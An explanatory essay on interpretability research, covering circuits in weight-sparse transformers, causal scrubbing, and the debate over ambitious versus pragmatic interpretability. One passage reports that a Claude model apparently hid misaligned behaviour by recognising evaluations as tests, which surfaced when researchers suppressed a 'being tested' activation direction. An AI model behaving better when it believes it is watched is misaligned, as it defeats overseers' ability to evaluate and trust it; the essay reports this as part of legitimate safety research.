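The best explanations so far come from networks trained to be easy to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, with as few as one weight in 1,000 nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code, and used a program to find the smallest circuit that could do each task.

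To test a circuit, they froze every activation outside it at its average value. At the same level of accuracy, circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than circuits in comparable dense networks. Removing the circuit and keeping the rest severely damaged performance.

One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in two steps:

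1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the network closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the network would then close nested lists with too few brackets. The network made this mistake, and so did similarly capable dense networks. Correctly predicting a failure nobody had looked for is much stronger evidence for an explanation than a plausible label is.

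The process was only partly automatic. A program found the circuits, but people then spent about a day interpreting each of the three they studied closely. They also left many connections unexplained. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The other 32 presumably matter for other text. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections.

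Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing components at their average activations isn't a perfect test of faithfulness. A stricter test, *causal scrubbing*, replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the behaviour should persist.

Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers don't expect sparse networks to match the leading models. Instead, they have begun training sparse networks alongside dense ones, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two. In one test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and transferred the change to a four-layer dense one, which became much more likely to output the other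 type of quotation mark.

### Full understanding or useful tasks?

Leo Gao, who led this work, argues that researchers should keep aiming to understand neural networks fully. One of his reasons is an analogy with debugging software. A programmer who prints out a few values learns a little from each experiment, while one who uses a debugger can suddenly see that several assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks that seeing inside a model could settle questions that its behaviour leaves open, such as whether it is scheming. He also expects safety methods to be more likely to keep working on future models if people know why they work.

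Gao thinks the field can measure progress without an exact definition of full understanding. He points out that AI capabilities have advanced quickly although nobody can define general intelligence precisely. He would replace activations with ones predicted from descriptions, as Paulo and Belrose did, and test circuits with causal scrubbing. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, and he takes this as a reason to work towards passing them.

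Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. The obstacles it lists include superposition and *self-repair*, in which other parts of a network compensate when a researcher disables one. Sparse autoencoders also leave errors that show no sign of disappearing, and the team sees no sign that networks designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough for leading models. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed the team's leader, Neel Nanda, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision is probably dead.

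The team now chooses tasks with a measurable result that relates to safety, and tries the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in an existing set of tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda (2025) emphasises in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

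This is good evidence that partial understanding can be useful, but not that it will be enough. Nobody knows the true rate of misaligned behaviour, so the test can't show how much of it the method missed. The DeepMind team says it can't rule out that ambitious work will succeed with more time.

Some replies to the team do argue from other sciences. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and thinks demanding practical results within ten years discourages discoveries of that kind. Another cites the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who argued that an approach wins acceptance by solving a few problems its field considers urgent. The first argument relies on two famous successes and leaves out curious researchers whose work led to no such discovery, so it is weak evidence about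 what the next researcher should work on.

Both sides want explanations that make testable predictions, so they disagree less than they seem to. One test of understanding the DeepMind team would accept is handcrafting inputs that make a model fail. The overlong list that fooled the bracket circuit is such an input, though neither side makes the connection. It is still unclear whether anyone can make such predictions about more complicated behaviour than closing brackets in a model thousands of times larger.
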